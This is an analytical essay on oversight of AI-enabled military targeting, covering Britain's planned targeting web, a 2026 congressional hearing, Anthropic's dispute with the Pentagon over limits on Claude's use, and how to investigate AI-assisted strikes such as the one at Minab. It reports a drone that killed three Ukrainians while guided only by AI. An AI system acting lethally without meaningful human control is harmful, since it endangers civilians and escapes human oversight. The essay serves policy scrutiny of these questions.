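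### Britain's targeting plans and its civilian-harm records

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. The web would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that an aircraft or drone could attack a threat that a ship had detected. The government argues mainly that the war in Ukraine has shown how much depends on finding and hitting targets before the enemy does.

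*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, links plans for autonomous targeting to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Müller and colleagues also cite Overton's earlier criticism that the ministry's AI directive is "a doctrine of process, not prohibition". A process can still protect civilians, but only if someone measures its results.

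Britain's record on this is poor. For years the Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in a 2018 drone strike. Such a low number could reflect precise weapons and careful planning, or a failure to look for casualties. A ministry that learns of only one harmful incident in ten has a 12 percent chance of hearing about none of the first 20. It could then introduce a system that doubled the harm and not notice.

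Britain should therefore start recording casualties from its strikes before the targeting web enters service. The records should include reports from residents, hospitals and outside investigators as well as aircraft footage, which cannot show how many people are inside a collapsed building. Without figures from before the change, nobody could tell whether AI had made strikes safer or more dangerous.

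### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio reported. They spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass laws. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

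The hearing record also includes an August New York Times report about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while guided only by AI, and a study of how the armed group Boko Haram uses advanced AI. Both show that rules for one country's forces cover only part of the danger.

Two of the organisations represented want much more than better supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are adequate rules. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), by campaign groups, asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the chain of decisions that leads to an attack.

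A moratorium would prevent over-reliance on AI recommendations, but it might also stop staff from using software to spot a school on an old target list. The witnesses' narrower claim about human approval has better support, because people have approved wrong recommendations both in experiments and in past incidents. No one from the Pentagon or a supplier was a witness, so members could not ask how long reviewers had spent on each target in Iran. A committee with power over the defence budget would be better placed to demand that information.

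### Who may set limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven during the Iran war, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these conditions on 27 February, the day before the war began, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) traces the tension to the military's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

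The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. It did so under two different laws, and the courts have reached different results:

- In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

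On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government's argument about authority is strong because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's board. A supplier that can change or withdraw a model could also affect an operation it knows little about. This would be a problem even if the supplier's values were excellent, because the next supplier might have different ones.

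Anthropic's side can reply that companies normally decide what they sell and for what purpose. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else without labeling the company a danger. Developers may also know of weaknesses that buyers have not found. If a developer says its model is too unreliable to select targets alone, testers should take that as seriously as an aircraft maker's warning about maximum load.

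The Pentagon's refusal left the limits to its own policy, and one expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that officials can reinterpret or waive such directives. Human Rights Watch sees the refusal as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The evidence is weaker than that, because a ministry may reject a supplier's veto even over something it has no plan to do.

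Anthropic's conditions would have done little to protect the children at Minab. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even if Claude had played a part in that strike, it would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". According to Amnesty International USA, he also said he did not know whether or how the military had used the software to select targets. A supplier cannot enforce a limit on uses it cannot see, and this limit required only the kind of human approval that had failed at Minab.

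Legislatures are best placed to set the outer limits because they can bind the ministry and every supplier at once. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that without action by Congress, contractors, technology companies and officials will make the rules. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

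Until such a law exists, a drafter can address part of the dispute in the contract. The supplier should disclose known weaknesses and should be unable to change a fielded model without the unit's consent. The unit should keep the last approved version so that it can continue using the model if the supplier withdraws. In return, the supplier should receive enough information about incidents, with secret details removed, to find faults in its product.

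### What an investigation must reconstruct

Amnesty International USA wants the Minab investigation to cover intelligence, targeting decisions, precautions and the use of AI. For any strike that involves software, investigators should be able to answer more specific questions:

1. How did the target enter the system, and what evidence supported it on that day?
2. Which programs added, ranked or changed it, and in which versions?
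3. What did each person see, for how long, and what could they have looked up?
4. Who had doubts, whom did they tell, and what happened next?
5. Which limits and warnings applied, and who waived or bypassed them?
6. Does the same version produce the same recommendation from the same data?

To answer the last question, the force must keep old versions of software and data. Investigators can then change one fact at a time, for instance by adding a recent image, and see whether the recommendation changes. They should also show the original file to reviewers who do not know what happened. If eight out of ten approve the strike, replacing the officer who originally approved it will not prevent the next mistake.

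The answers should lead to different changes:

| What investigators find | What should change |
| --- | --- |
| No rule covered the failure | Add a requirement and a test for it |
| People had time to follow the rule but did not | Change supervision and incentives, since another rule would add little |
| People could not follow the rule in the time available | Reduce the number of cases or allow more time |
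| People followed the rule and still missed the error | Give the check a separate source of information |
| The unit used the system outside its limits | Stop that use until lawyers and testers have reviewed it |

Investigators should share urgent findings before the final report is finished. If an old database entry caused a strike on a school, staff still choosing targets need to know within days so they can search for similar entries. The full findings should go to someone who can act if the ministry does not. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases the Minab investigation.

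Every change to the framework should have a named owner, a deadline and a test. The test should include variations on the original failure, because a fix may catch only the case that prompted it. If that case was a school on a former base, for example, the test should also include a clinic in a former barracks. Six months later, someone who did not design the change should plant similar errors again and count how many go undetected.
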